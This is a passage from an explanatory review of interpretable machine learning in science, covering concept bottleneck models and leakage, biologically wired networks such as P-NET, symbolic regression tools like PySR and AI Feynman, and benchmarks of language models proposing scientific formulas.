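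Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition in terms of mutual information, I. A unit leaks information about the answer if

I(Ĉ_i ; Y) > I(C_i ; Y)

where Ĉ_i is the unit's output, C_i is the true value of the concept and Y is the answer. In other words, the unit reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. To detect it, the paper proposes predicting the answer from the concepts least related to it, then adding the others one at a time. If the learned scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, the scores leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each score to yes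 or no before it reaches f. Rounding limits how much information a single unit can carry, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units could convey a surprising amount about an image.

### Protein models with 718 concepts

The largest scientific test of the idea is *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024), from the biotechnology company Genentech. The researchers trained protein models to fill in hidden amino acids and gave them 718 named concepts. Fourteen are quantities that standard software calculates from a protein's sequence, such as electric charge and molecular weight. The other 704 are database labels, including the organism the protein comes from, its molecular function and its place in the cell.

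These concepts do not contain enough information to reconstruct a protein, so the model also has an "unknown" part for everything else. For each hidden position it computes

p = softmax(W · [z, h])

where z holds the concept scores, each multiplied by a short learned list of numbers, h is the unknown part, and softmax turns the results into probabilities for the possible amino acids. Because W is a single layer of weights, a biologist can look up how much each concept raises or lowers the score of each amino acid. Training combines the error on hidden amino acids, the error on the concepts and a penalty when z and h point in similar directions. Ismail and colleagues train the last layer on true concept values, so it cannot learn to exploit extra information in the scores. They acknowledge that some information about the named concepts can still end up in h.

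To change a protein, the user chooses a concept and whether to raise or lower it. The program finds the amino acids that push the concept the other way and hides them, about 5% of the sequence. It then sets the concept to its highest or lowest value and fills in the hidden amino acids. Ismail and colleagues tested this on the 14 calculable concepts, using 10,000 proteins for each direction. The concept moved the right way almost every time, and about three times as far as in models that received concept values as extra input. When they changed two concepts at once, both moved the right way in 94% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance.

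Part of the advantage over one rival comes from choosing carefully which amino acids to hide. That rival hid them at random, and Ismail and colleagues' own tests show that choosing the places carefully doubles the effect. The other rival also chose its places carefully, so the comparison with it is fairer. A bigger limitation is that the 14 concepts are the easiest to control and check. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of three particular amino acids in the sequence. The tests do not address whether a protein has acquired a new molecular function, which is much harder to determine.

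The researchers also redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody with a large water-repelling patch that may make it clump together. With up to five amino acid changes, the concept model reduced the water-repelling score more than every rival except LaMBO-2, which was trained for this single property. The new designs stayed close to the original antibody, according to software analysis. These results are computational, and laboratory tests would be needed to show whether the new versions dissolve better.

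Ismail and colleagues measured the cost of the concepts by perplexity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 33 for random guesses among all the symbols the model uses. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely amino acids. On 10,000 antibodies, the results were:

| Parameters | Concept bottleneck | LBSTER (ordinary) | ESM2 (ordinary) | Best model given concept values as input |
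|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 4.29 | 8.20 | – | 4.07 |
| 150 million | 3.20 | 2.97 | 4.84 | 2.62 |
| 650 million | 2.48 | – | 3.41 | – |
| 3 billion | 2.50 | – | 3.01 | – |

At 150 million parameters, the concept model's perplexity was about 8% higher than LBSTER's but much lower than ESM2's. At the other sizes, it beat the ordinary models. The gap between LBSTER and ESM2 at 150 million parameters is far larger than the gap between the concept model and LBSTER, so the bottleneck seems to reduce performance only slightly. The comparison is not exact, since ESM2 was trained on a different collection of proteins. Some of the concept model's accuracy also comes from its unknown part, whose numbers have no names, and Ismail and colleagues expect that removing this part would reduce performance unacceptably.

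The named weights mostly agree with textbook chemistry. Acidic amino acids lower the charge, basic ones raise it, and histidine counts for more at pH 6 than at pH 7. But tryptophan has a negative weight for molecular weight, even though it is the heaviest amino acid. Ismail and colleagues attribute this to biases in the data, but a reader who did not know the chemistry could mistake it for a fact about proteins.

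### Concepts taken from a trained model

An expert's list of concepts may omit what a task requires or include things an image cannot show. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, 2026) found concepts such as "warm to the touch" in lists that language models had written for photographs of skin. Their method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, takes the concepts from a network that has already learned the task.

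The method of De Santis and colleagues begins with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the original network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate the feature strongly and ten that do not, and proposes a name. They treat the name as a hypothesis, so GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images, and a new concept layer learns from those labels. A simple classifier combines the concept scores, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts in each decision small.

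De Santis and colleagues compared models in which, on average, five concepts accounted for at least 95% of a decision. Their method identified 73.7% of birds correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best rival concept model and 76.7% for the original network. The three figures were 72.8%, 64.6% and 79.4% on skin lesions, and they were 72.2%, 62.2% and 76.2% on a general collection of photographs. The method recovered much of the accuracy that earlier concept models lost. However, De Santis told MIT News, in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, that uninterpretable models still do better.

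They also checked for leakage by replacing the concept names with random words. On the bird photographs, real concepts did better than random words when a decision used three to five of them. With ten or more, the random words did about as well, so the names added little to accuracy. Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and the part of the network that recognises each concept remains opaque. In the skin model, for instance, some concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 had misread the highlighting around the mole.

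### Networks wired like a cell

Biologists have catalogued thousands of processes and structures in the cell and recorded how they relate to one another. One such catalogue, the Gene Ontology, is a graph in which specific entries, such as the repair of a certain kind of DNA damage, belong to broader ones, such as DNA repair. *The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* describes how Ma and colleagues used the ontology in 2018 to build DCell, a network whose parts correspond to its entries.

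DCell predicts how well yeast grows after someone deletes certain genes. Its network passes the effect of a deletion from the genes to the small processes they take part in, then to larger processes, and finally to growth. According to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*, DCell predicts about as well as an unconstrained network. If a deletion strongly changes the units for one process, a biologist can hypothesize that the deletion affects growth through that process and test this in yeast.

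The same review describes a case in which the biology did not help. DeepGO used the ontology to predict a protein's function from its sequence, but its developers later got better results from a network that ignored the ontology's hierarchy. The newer method also compared each protein with similar ones of known function, so dropping the hierarchy may not account for all of the improvement. On a related task, *DeepPheno* reports that building an ontology into the output layer improved predictions of what happens when an organism loses a gene.

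P-NET applies the idea to prostate cancer. It predicts whether a tumour is primary or has spread, using mutations and extra or missing copies of genes in 1,013 patients. Its 9,229 gene units feed into units for 3,073 biological pathways, arranged so that specific pathways lead to more general ones. After training, an attribution method called DeepLIFT scores each unit's importance. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, which introduced the model, reports that P-NET predicted better than other models, including densely connected networks.

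The scores led researchers to *MDM4*, whose protein restrains the tumour suppressor p53. Laboratory experiments published with P-NET supported a role for the gene, and *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes it as a potential treatment target. The experiments are evidence about *MDM4* whether or not the network's reasoning was sound, as in Duede's account of discovery and justification. They don't show that the other highly ranked genes and pathways matter.

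### Testing the importance scores

A unit can score highly because of the patients' data, the network's wiring or its random initial weights. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tried to separate these causes in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*.

To find the effect of the starting weights, researchers retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, and many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In each of the last two layers, the top-ranked unit in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. In DTox, another biologically wired model, the correlation between the scores of two retrained networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one run could almost reverse the ranking of another. Of 25 models of this kind that the researchers reviewed, only one had originally been trained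 more than once.

Averaging over many runs reduces this problem but cannot remove a bias that every run shares. Biologists have linked some genes to many pathways and others to very few, and a well-connected unit receives more information whatever the data contain. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the answer perfectly. All the inputs were equally useful, so any differences in importance had to come from the wiring. The differences were clear and recurred from run to run. In the network trained on real data, the highest-ranked units scored well above this control, but many others did not.

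In a further control, they shuffled the patients' outcomes so there was no real pattern to learn. P-NET then predicted no better than chance, but it still produced stable importance scores, which were about as large as those from the real outcomes and had a correlation of 0.48 with them. P-NET's designers had already adjusted the scores for each unit's number of direct connections, but this did not correct for longer paths through the network.

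Esser-Skala and Fortelny then subtracted the shuffled scores from the real ones. The score for *AR*, the androgen receptor gene, stayed high, which fits its well-known role in prostate cancer. The score for *MDM4* also stayed positive, but the score for *TP53*, the gene for p53, became negative. The wiring alone would have produced *TP53*'s high score in P-NET, so that score was no evidence of the gene's relevance to cancer. This does not show that *TP53* is irrelevant.

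They repeated the analysis on lung, breast, bowel and prostate cancer. Correlations between the scores for any two cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This suggests that much of the apparent agreement came from the wiring, but the correction may also have removed some real agreement, since different cancers share many mutations.

All these controls keep the biological wiring and vary the data or the starting weights, so they do not show whether the biology makes P-NET more accurate. P-NET follows known pathways, but it also has far fewer connections than a dense network, and that alone can help when there are only about a thousand patients. A control for this would shuffle which genes feed which pathways while keeping each unit's number of connections. If the shuffled network predicted just as well, the benefit would come from sparsity,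 and P-NET's accuracy would not be evidence that its units represent the pathways they are named after. If it predicted worse, the known biology would explain some of the accuracy, but each pathway's importance would still need a separate test.

In a later paper, *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, P-NET's designers write that a reusability study validated the model's usability and robustness. But robustness can refer to the predictions or to the rankings, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the predictions could stay good while the rankings changed. The experiments on *MDM4* support the rankings more strongly, but only for that gene.

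*A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* observes that researchers often interpret a trained model, find relationships that biologists already knew, and present them as evidence that the model is plausible. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a network built from known relationships would show some of them even if it had learned nothing in training. A high score for a named unit is a reason to investigate if it persists after retraining and exceeds what the wiring alone would produce.

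### Concepts that nobody has named

A fixed vocabulary still allows some discoveries. P-NET could suggest a new role for *MDM4* because the gene was already in the network, and a concept model could reveal an unexpected link between two familiar properties. But neither could identify a process that was missing from its vocabulary. The systematic review recommends minimizing internal quantities that biologists cannot easily link to known biology. This makes a network easier to read, but it also removes quantities that might represent something unfamiliar.

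The usual compromise is to let f use some extra information from the input along with the named concepts. Koh and colleagues point out the drawback of such a side channel. If a user corrects "bone spur", the side channel may still carry information about bone spurs, so the correction may not change everything it should. The unknown part of the protein models has the same weakness, which the penalty on overlap reduces but does not remove.

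An extra unit may not represent the missing concept. In Mahinpei and colleagues' model with three numbers, two had their own units. The researchers added an unlabelled unit, hoping it would represent the third number. It did so only in some runs, and it sometimes also carried information about the other two.

New concepts are easier to handle when they combine old ones. Ismail and colleagues trained a small image model on digits in seven colours, describing each colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. The model could then generate digits in three colours that were not in its training data. They have not tested this on proteins. They also propose a way to add a completely new concept to a trained model, but someone would first have to define the concept and label examples of it. The method of De Santis and colleagues can find features that no expert listed, but it relies on GPT-4.1 to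 describe them, so a feature with no ordinary description is likely to get a wrong or vague name.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should accept some leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if nobody included scales among its concepts. He calls leakage benign if it improves accuracy and the user's corrections still work. To encourage this kind of leakage, he also trains the model to answer well when all the concepts have their true values. This is reasonable for a doctor who wants accurate predictions that they can correct, but it helps a scientist less, because the information that makes up for the missing concept remains unnamed.

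Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to check the list of concepts. If a model's concept scores predict the answer much better than the true concept labels do, the list probably lacks something important, but a person still has to work out what. In a toy example, they used expert knowledge to divide a poorly chosen concept into more useful ones.

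## Models that end in an equation

Concept models and networks wired like a cell have names for some of their parts, but much of their calculation remains hard to read. If a model is a short equation, a reader can follow the whole calculation from input to output. Symbolic regression searches for such an equation, looking for both its form and its numbers. Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form, such as y = ax + b, and adjusts only the numbers a and b.

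Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, describe how Johannes Kepler searched by hand for a formula that fit the data for Mars. He spent four years and made about 40 failed attempts before he found that the planet's orbit was an ellipse. A computer can try formulas much faster, but an alphabet of 15 symbols for variables, numbers and operations gives about 577 billion strings of ten symbols, and each further symbol multiplies that number by 15. Many of these strings are not valid formulas, but testing the valid ones in order of length could still take longer than the age of the universe.

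A program also cannot simply look for the best fit, because a long enough formula can fit anything, including the noise. It has to trade error against length, for instance by minimising

score(E) = error(E) + p · C(E)

where E is a formula, C(E) is its complexity and p sets how much each extra piece must reduce the error to be worth including. Complexity is usually the number of variables, constants and operations, so 3.2 + x has a complexity of 3. Suppose that the best formula with 3 pieces has an error of 0.30, the best with 7 has 0.05 and the best with 20 has 0.049. If p is 0.01, their scores are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.249, and the formula with 7 pieces wins.

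### An evolutionary search

PySR, a free program that scientists in many fields use, finds formulas by imitating natural selection. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes how it works. By default it starts with 40 separate populations, each of 1,000 random formulas with a complexity of 3, and then repeats these steps:

1. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and ranks them by fit. The best one usually wins, but one time in ten the program passes over it and considers the next.
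2. It copies the winner and makes a random change, such as altering a constant, turning a plus into a times, or adding or deleting a piece. Occasionally it swaps parts between two winners instead.
3. If the change makes the fit worse, the program may still keep the new formula. The probability is roughly exp(−(L* − L)/(αT)), where L and L* are the old and new errors, α is a constant and T is a "temperature" that falls during each round. The search therefore explores widely at first and becomes stricter later.
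4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population. Replacing the worst one instead could let an early success take over too quickly.
5. After many such changes, the program simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical method.
6. Some formulas then move between populations, and the best ones found so far re-enter the search.

PySR simplifies formulas late because a useless formula can lead to a useful one. The formula x·x − x·x equals zero, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. PySR also varies its length penalty, penalising whichever lengths are currently common, so that it keeps working on short and long formulas at the same time. It outputs the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, and the user chooses among them.

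Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists had originally found from data, including Hubble's law and Kepler's third law. He used the historical measurements where he could get them easily and otherwise generated noisy data. PySR found seven of the laws in all five attempts, but never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. It succeeded in 35 of 45 attempts, compared with 22 for the next best program and none for two programs based entirely on neural networks. Cranmer notes that he knew best how to run his own software. He also counted a success if the right law appeared anywhere on the list of equations a program returned, and he identified it by eye. A scientist looking for an unknown law would have to choose from the list without knowing the answer.

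One of the nine, Bode's law, shows that a short and accurate formula may not be a law of nature. It gives the planets' distances from the Sun, in multiples of Earth's distance, as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. It works well as far as Uranus but puts Neptune at 38.8, when the true distance is about 30. Astronomers know of no mechanism that would produce the pattern.

### Choosing terms from a library

Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced a more restricted method in 2016, called sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. It applies to systems that change over time, and the user supplies a library of terms that the equation might contain. For the size x of an animal population, the library might be 1, x, x², x³ and sin x. SINDy then looks for the coefficients in

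dx/dt = ξ₁ + ξ₂x + ξ₃x² + ξ₄x³ + ξ₅ sin x

With measurements from many moments, it can do this by minimising

‖Ẋ − Θ(X)Ξ‖² + λ‖Ξ‖₁

Here Ẋ lists the measured rates of change, Θ(X) holds the value of every library term at every moment, and Ξ holds the coefficients. The first part is the squared error, and the second is a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes unneeded coefficients to exactly zero. Brunton and his colleagues also used a simpler procedure, which fits all the coefficients, sets the small ones to zero, refits the rest and repeats. If the population really grows at a rate of 0.5x − 0.01x², the method should end with ξ₂ = 0.5, ξ₃ = −0.01 and zeros elsewhere.

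This is much faster than evolving formulas, because each fit only requires solving linear equations. But SINDy can only find sums of terms in its library. If growth levels off as 0.5x/(1 + 0.1x), the library above can only approximate it, and the resulting powers of x would suggest the wrong biological mechanism. The method also needs rates of change, and calculating these from noisy measurements magnifies the noise.

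### Splitting a formula into parts

The near-decomposability that Simon saw in complex systems makes formulas easier to find. If a formula is the sum of two parts that share no variables, and each part has a million candidates, searching for the parts separately means testing two million formulas instead of a trillion pairs.

AI Feynman, the program that Udrescu and Tegmark built, checks whether such a split exists before it looks for the parts. If F(a, b) is a function of a plus a function of b, then changing b has the same effect whatever the value of a, so

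F(a, b) − F(a, b′) − F(a′, b) + F(a′, b′) = 0

With a = b = 1 and a′ = b′ = 2, the result for a² + 3b is 4 − 7 − 7 + 10 = 0, as it should be. For ab it is 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1, so ab is not a sum of this kind. The program detects products like ab with a similar test that multiplies and divides instead of adding and subtracting: (1 × 4)/(2 × 2) = 1.

A table of measurements rarely contains all four combinations of values. AI Feynman therefore trains a neural network on the data and uses the network's output wherever a measurement is missing. The network remains opaque, but it is used only to help find a formula that people can read and check against the original data.

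For Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the program received nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and three coordinates for each body. It reduced these to six ratios by requiring both sides of the equation to have the same units. Using the network, the program then found that four of the ratios mattered only through two differences, which left four quantities. It also found that the force was a function of the mass ratio multiplied by a function of the other three quantities. It solved for one function and the reciprocal of the other with simple polynomials. Overall, the program found all 100 equations in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier software found 71. On a harder set, it found 90%, compared with 15% for the earlier software.

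*Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that these tests miss sums whose parts share a variable, such as g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₂, x₃), and products with a constant added. For example, ab + 5 has the values 6, 7, 7 and 9 at the four points above. The sum test gives 6 − 7 − 7 + 9 = 1 and the product test gives 54/49, so the formula fails both. *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) covers this case by testing for the more general form F(g(a) + h(b)). It divides the output's rate of change with a by its rate of change with b, and checks whether the ratio is a function of a times a function of b. For ab + 5 the ratio is b/a, which passes.

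Tests based on rates of change require a very accurate network. If each value is off by up to 0.01, the four-point sum could be off by 0.04. Converting that sum into a rate means dividing by 0.01 when the steps in a and b are 0.1, so the error in the rate could reach 4. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports a way of fitting networks that makes the rates in this test about 1,200 times more accurate than standard training does.

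### Distilling a network part by part

Miles Cranmer and colleagues, in a 2020 paper called *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, built the split into the network. They used a graph network, which treats a system as a set of objects that affect one another in pairs. It predicts the acceleration of object i as

aᵢ = φᵥ(xᵢ, Σⱼ φₑ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where x describes an object, φₑ is a small network that computes a "message" for each pair, and φᵥ is another that turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. They trained this on simulated particles, with a penalty that kept the messages short. The messages turned out to be close to the true forces, or to simple combinations of their components. Symbolic regression could then find a formula for φₑ alone, from its inputs and outputs, instead of a single formula for the motion of every particle at once.

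Pablo Lemos, Cranmer and others later applied this method to about 30 years of positions for the Sun, planets and moons. The network had to learn the bodies' masses as well as the force between them, and symbolic regression on the force gave Newton's law of gravitation. But they had built in Newton's second and third laws and the symmetries of space, which left far fewer possible forces. Without this structure, a network trained on orbits can imply a very different force law (below).

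Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), introduced by Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues in 2024, are designed so that every part is simple enough to read. Each connection in a KAN applies a curve that training adjusts, and each unit only adds its inputs, whereas a standard network applies a fixed function in each unit. The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables, over a limited range, can be built from addition and functions of one variable. For example, the product ab of two positive numbers is the exponential of ln a + ln b, so a KAN can multiply them using two logarithm curves and an exponential. The user can plot each curve and replace it with a familiar function of the same shape.

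Liu and colleagues reported that KANs were more accurate than ordinary networks of similar or larger size. On the knot problem from Duede's argument, a KAN with about 200 parameters was right about 82% of the time, while the original network, with about 300,000 parameters, was right 78% of the time. Later in 2024, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang made a more even comparison in *KAN or MLP* by giving both kinds of network the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks did better at recognising images, processing text and audio, and general prediction tasks, and KANs did better only at representing formulas. Ordinary networks with the same type of adjustable curves matched or beat KANs on formulas too. The main remaining reason to choose a KAN is that people can read its curves, as long as the network is small.

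### Rediscovery and discovery

Most of these successes are rediscoveries. They are useful tests because the right answer is known, but researchers can also use that answer to decide which variables to measure, which operations to allow and which candidate formula to accept. Anyone who claims a new formula has to justify these choices in some other way.

Cranmer's team reported a new formula that estimates the density of dark matter at a point from the masses and positions of nearby clumps. It was less accurate than their network on data similar to the training data, but more accurate on unusually dense regions that they had left out of training. Cranmer's description of PySR lists other new formulas found by the program's users, for cloud cover, electron transfer in materials, international trade and the population of gravitational-wave sources.

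One of the best-tested cases comes from physicists at Emory University in Atlanta. They did not use symbolic regression, but they divided their network according to an equation and fitted a known formula to one of its parts. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with tiny solid grains floating in it. The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*. They assumed that the horizontal acceleration of grain i has three parts:

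aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + fᵢ(env) − γᵢvᵢ

Here fᵢⱼ is the push or pull of grain j on grain i, fᵢ(env) is the effect of the surroundings and γᵢvᵢ is the drag of the gas on a grain moving at velocity vᵢ. All the forces are divided by the grain's mass. A separate small network learned each part. The network for fᵢⱼ received the horizontal distance between two grains, their heights and a number standing for each grain's size. The network for the surroundings received one grain's position and size number, and the drag network received only the size number. Nobody knew the grains' exact masses, so Yu and colleagues used each grain's average height as its size number, since heavier grains float lower.

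Yu and colleagues ran five experiments with 9 to 18 plastic grains, about 8 to 13 thousandths of a millimetre across. A magnet kept the grains swirling so they passed each other at many distances, and a scanning laser recorded their positions in three dimensions 200 times a second. The model explained more than 99% of the variation in acceleration in data held back from training. Yu and colleagues point out that this shows only that the sum of the model's three parts is right. As with the two modules that predict a plant's growth, the networks could have divided the total wrongly among the parts.

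They therefore calculated each grain's mass in two ways. The drag network gave the grain's diameter, and so its mass, through a known law for drag in a thin gas. For the other estimate, they fitted the learned forces between grains at the same height to a standard formula for charges in a plasma:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the distance between the grains, A depends on their charges and λ, the screening length, describes how quickly the plasma weakens the force. The two estimates agreed well, although the researchers needed grains of known size to set the scale.

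Some of the results confirmed existing theory. Two grains at different heights exerted unequal forces on each other. When two nearly identical grains were close together, the lower one repelled the upper one about twice as strongly as the upper one repelled it. When the difference in height was larger, the upper grain attracted the lower one. Physicists had predicted this because ions streaming past a grain collect into a positively charged wake beneath it, which pulls on the grain below.

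Other results contradicted common assumptions. In the simplest theory, a grain's charge is proportional to its diameter, and therefore to the cube root of its mass, m^(1/3), so a grain with eight times the mass has twice the charge. The measured exponent of m ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, and at 0.80 the heavier grain would have more than five times the charge. The exponent rose with gas pressure, though the five experiments covered only three pressures. The screening length, which was supposed to depend only on the plasma, increased with grain size and varied almost threefold. An earlier experiment with a different method had also found an increase.

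To check whether the method itself was producing these deviations, Yu and colleagues simulated grains that obeyed the simple theory. The method recovered their charges correctly, which suggests that the unusual exponents are real. The screening length λ is harder to interpret because it partly describes the wakes as well as the plasma. Adding wakes to the simulation reduced the inferred value by 35%, and the standard formula does not fit the learned force exactly. The exponents describe a new regularity, but Yu and colleagues cannot explain its mechanism. The obvious candidate, collisions between ions and gas atoms, should push the exponents below 1/3.

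### Benchmarks and memorised formulas

Researchers now ask large language models to propose formulas, which a program then fits to the data. A language model can use its knowledge of the subject instead of changing formulas at random, but it may also have seen the answer in training. *LLM-ACES* (2026) describes a test in which a model repeatedly proposed equations, each time after being shown its best equation so far and that equation's error. The model reproduced 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly, which the paper takes as a sign that it had memorized them. A simple precaution is to replace variable names such as "mass" with x₀ and x₁, but this also removes the scientific context that makes a language model useful.

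In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the context and changed the equations. They made 111 of their 239 problems by solving a Feynman equation for a different variable, as when K = ½mv² becomes v = √(2K/m), and left out those that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a chemical reaction rate might include kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the problems with invented terms, the best results ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. These scores come from GPT-4o-mini and other models that are now well out of date. The precautions were also incomplete, since GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of the rearranged equations right without seeing any data. *A-SR* (2026) warns that such equations can keep recognisable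 pieces of the originals.

More recent tests use current models. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, collected 118 problems from 381 papers. To measure memory directly, they gave 14 models only a description of the variables and asked for the published formula. All the models could reproduce it for 11 problems, and none could for 46. They then added new terms to the published laws, such as an extra effect of distance in a law for earthquake shaking, and let the models gather data from a simulator. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the complete laws, the highest score, while GPT-4o-mini recovered none. GPT-6 recovered 39% of the laws based on formulas that no model had memorised.

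Across all the models, memory helped with recovering the published form of a law but not with finding the structure added to it. The models recovered the published form in 92% of the problems that every model had memorised and 61% of those that none had, but they recovered the complete law in only about 12% or 13% of each group. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law for the absorption of light, all 14 models found the published law and none found the added structure.

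Huang and colleagues also tested formulas on real data, where there was no hidden law to recover, and checked them against scientific requirements from the papers. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist. When they compared two models on the same problem, the one with the better fit also scored higher on scientific validity only 53.6% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. Models often failed to submit the best formula they had tried, so choosing a formula is a separate difficulty from finding one.

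*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) goes further and requires models to work out what the variables are. A program generates each of the 80 systems from a private random seed, so the equations cannot have been in a model's training data, and for most kinds of system it rejects any that match one of 300 named laws. The model is told what it can measure, but not how many hidden quantities there are or which measurements are useless. It runs experiments within a fixed budget and submits a set of equations, which must predict what happens under new conditions and interventions, and over much longer runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems (60%), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. This differs from recovering 42% of hidden laws, because a model passes here if its predictions are accurate, even when its equations differ from the true ones.

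### The limits of a good fit

Symbolic regression depends on having the right variables. Kepler's third law is short when written in terms of a planet's distance from the Sun, but the positions that astronomers record in the night sky also reflect the Earth's motion, and no comparably short law relates those positions. AI Feynman received all nine variables of Newton's law of gravitation and no irrelevant ones. Having the right variables is not enough, however. Ji and colleagues repeated 18 of their systems with every hidden quantity measured, and four models still failed in 55 of 72 attempts. A shortage of data did not explain most failures either. In 268 of the 490 failures in the main test, the experiments the model had run would have been enough if it had known the form of the equations.

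Many formulas can also fit the same noisy data. Between x = 0 and x = 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 never differ by more than 0.0003, so it would be hard to distinguish them using measurements with errors of 1%. But at x = 3, sin x is about 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5. In one of Ji and colleagues' ecological systems, a model revised its equations and reduced the error on its own data by 76%, but the new equations failed completely when the populations started at higher levels.

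Testing formulas outside the original range removes many of the wrong ones, but not all. Ji and colleagues found that 230 sets of equations passed their hidden tests, and 224 of these had different terms from the true equations. Some differences may be harmless, as when two expressions behave almost identically in every state the system can reach. But 25 of the 230 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. A biologist who took those equations to describe the mechanism would search for a nonexistent nutrient or overlook a real one.

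Even the correct equation may not show what causes what. Posner and colleagues recall a standard example from philosophy, in which a flagpole's height and the length of its shadow can each be calculated from the other, given the angle of the sun. The height explains the shadow's length, not the other way around, but the equation is the same for both calculations. To find out which one is the cause, someone has to intervene, for instance by shortening the pole, and see what changes.

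Some phenomena may have no short formula. Posner and colleagues note that biologists and neuroscientists often explain things by describing mechanisms, and that some fields may have no general laws. Nobody has found a short equation that gives a protein's shape from its sequence. A program like PySR will still return a list of formulas in such a case, but their error will fall only slowly as they get longer, and a formula accurate enough to be useful may be as hard to read as a neural network.

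## What interpretability costs in performance

If no short formula fits the data well, a scientist may have to choose between a readable model and an accurate one. Many researchers believe this choice arises almost everywhere, because a model simple enough to follow must leave something out. The evidence varies widely with the kind of data, and some readable models lose no accuracy but require far more resources to train.

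### Breiman and Rudin

In a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case for putting prediction first. He divided statisticians into two cultures. As Méndez Isla and colleagues describe them, the data-modelling culture treats a transparent model as a condition of legitimate knowledge, while the algorithmic culture judges a model mainly by its predictions. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on data models. He gave decision trees, which people can follow one question at a time, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His own method, random forests, combines the votes of many trees, and he gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On the records of 155 hepatitis patients, a random forest was wrong 12.3% of the time, compared with 17.4% for a logistic regression.

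Breiman argued that the purpose of a model is to provide accurate information about how the variables relate to the outcome, and that a model that predicts badly is a poor source of that information, however easy it is to read.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and the variables are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It may use more than 130 pieces of information, but a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well. Readable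 models also help people notice mistakes in the data, and correcting them can improve accuracy.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a general reason to expect accurate simple models, based on what researchers call the Rashomon set. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the loss (average error) of model f, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best:

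R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Suppose a model has a single weight w and a loss of 0.10 + (w − 0.37)², which is lowest at w = 0.37. If a scientist accepts a loss up to 0.02 above the minimum, w can lie anywhere between about 0.23 and 0.51, which includes the rounder numbers 0.25 and 0.5. If she accepts only an extra 0.0001, the range shrinks to 0.36–0.38 and contains neither. Any range at least 0.25 wide must contain a multiple of 0.25. Similarly, if every complicated model in F has a simple one close to it, a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Simple models are not guaranteed to be spread out in this way, so for real data the argument makes an accurate simple model likely but not certain.

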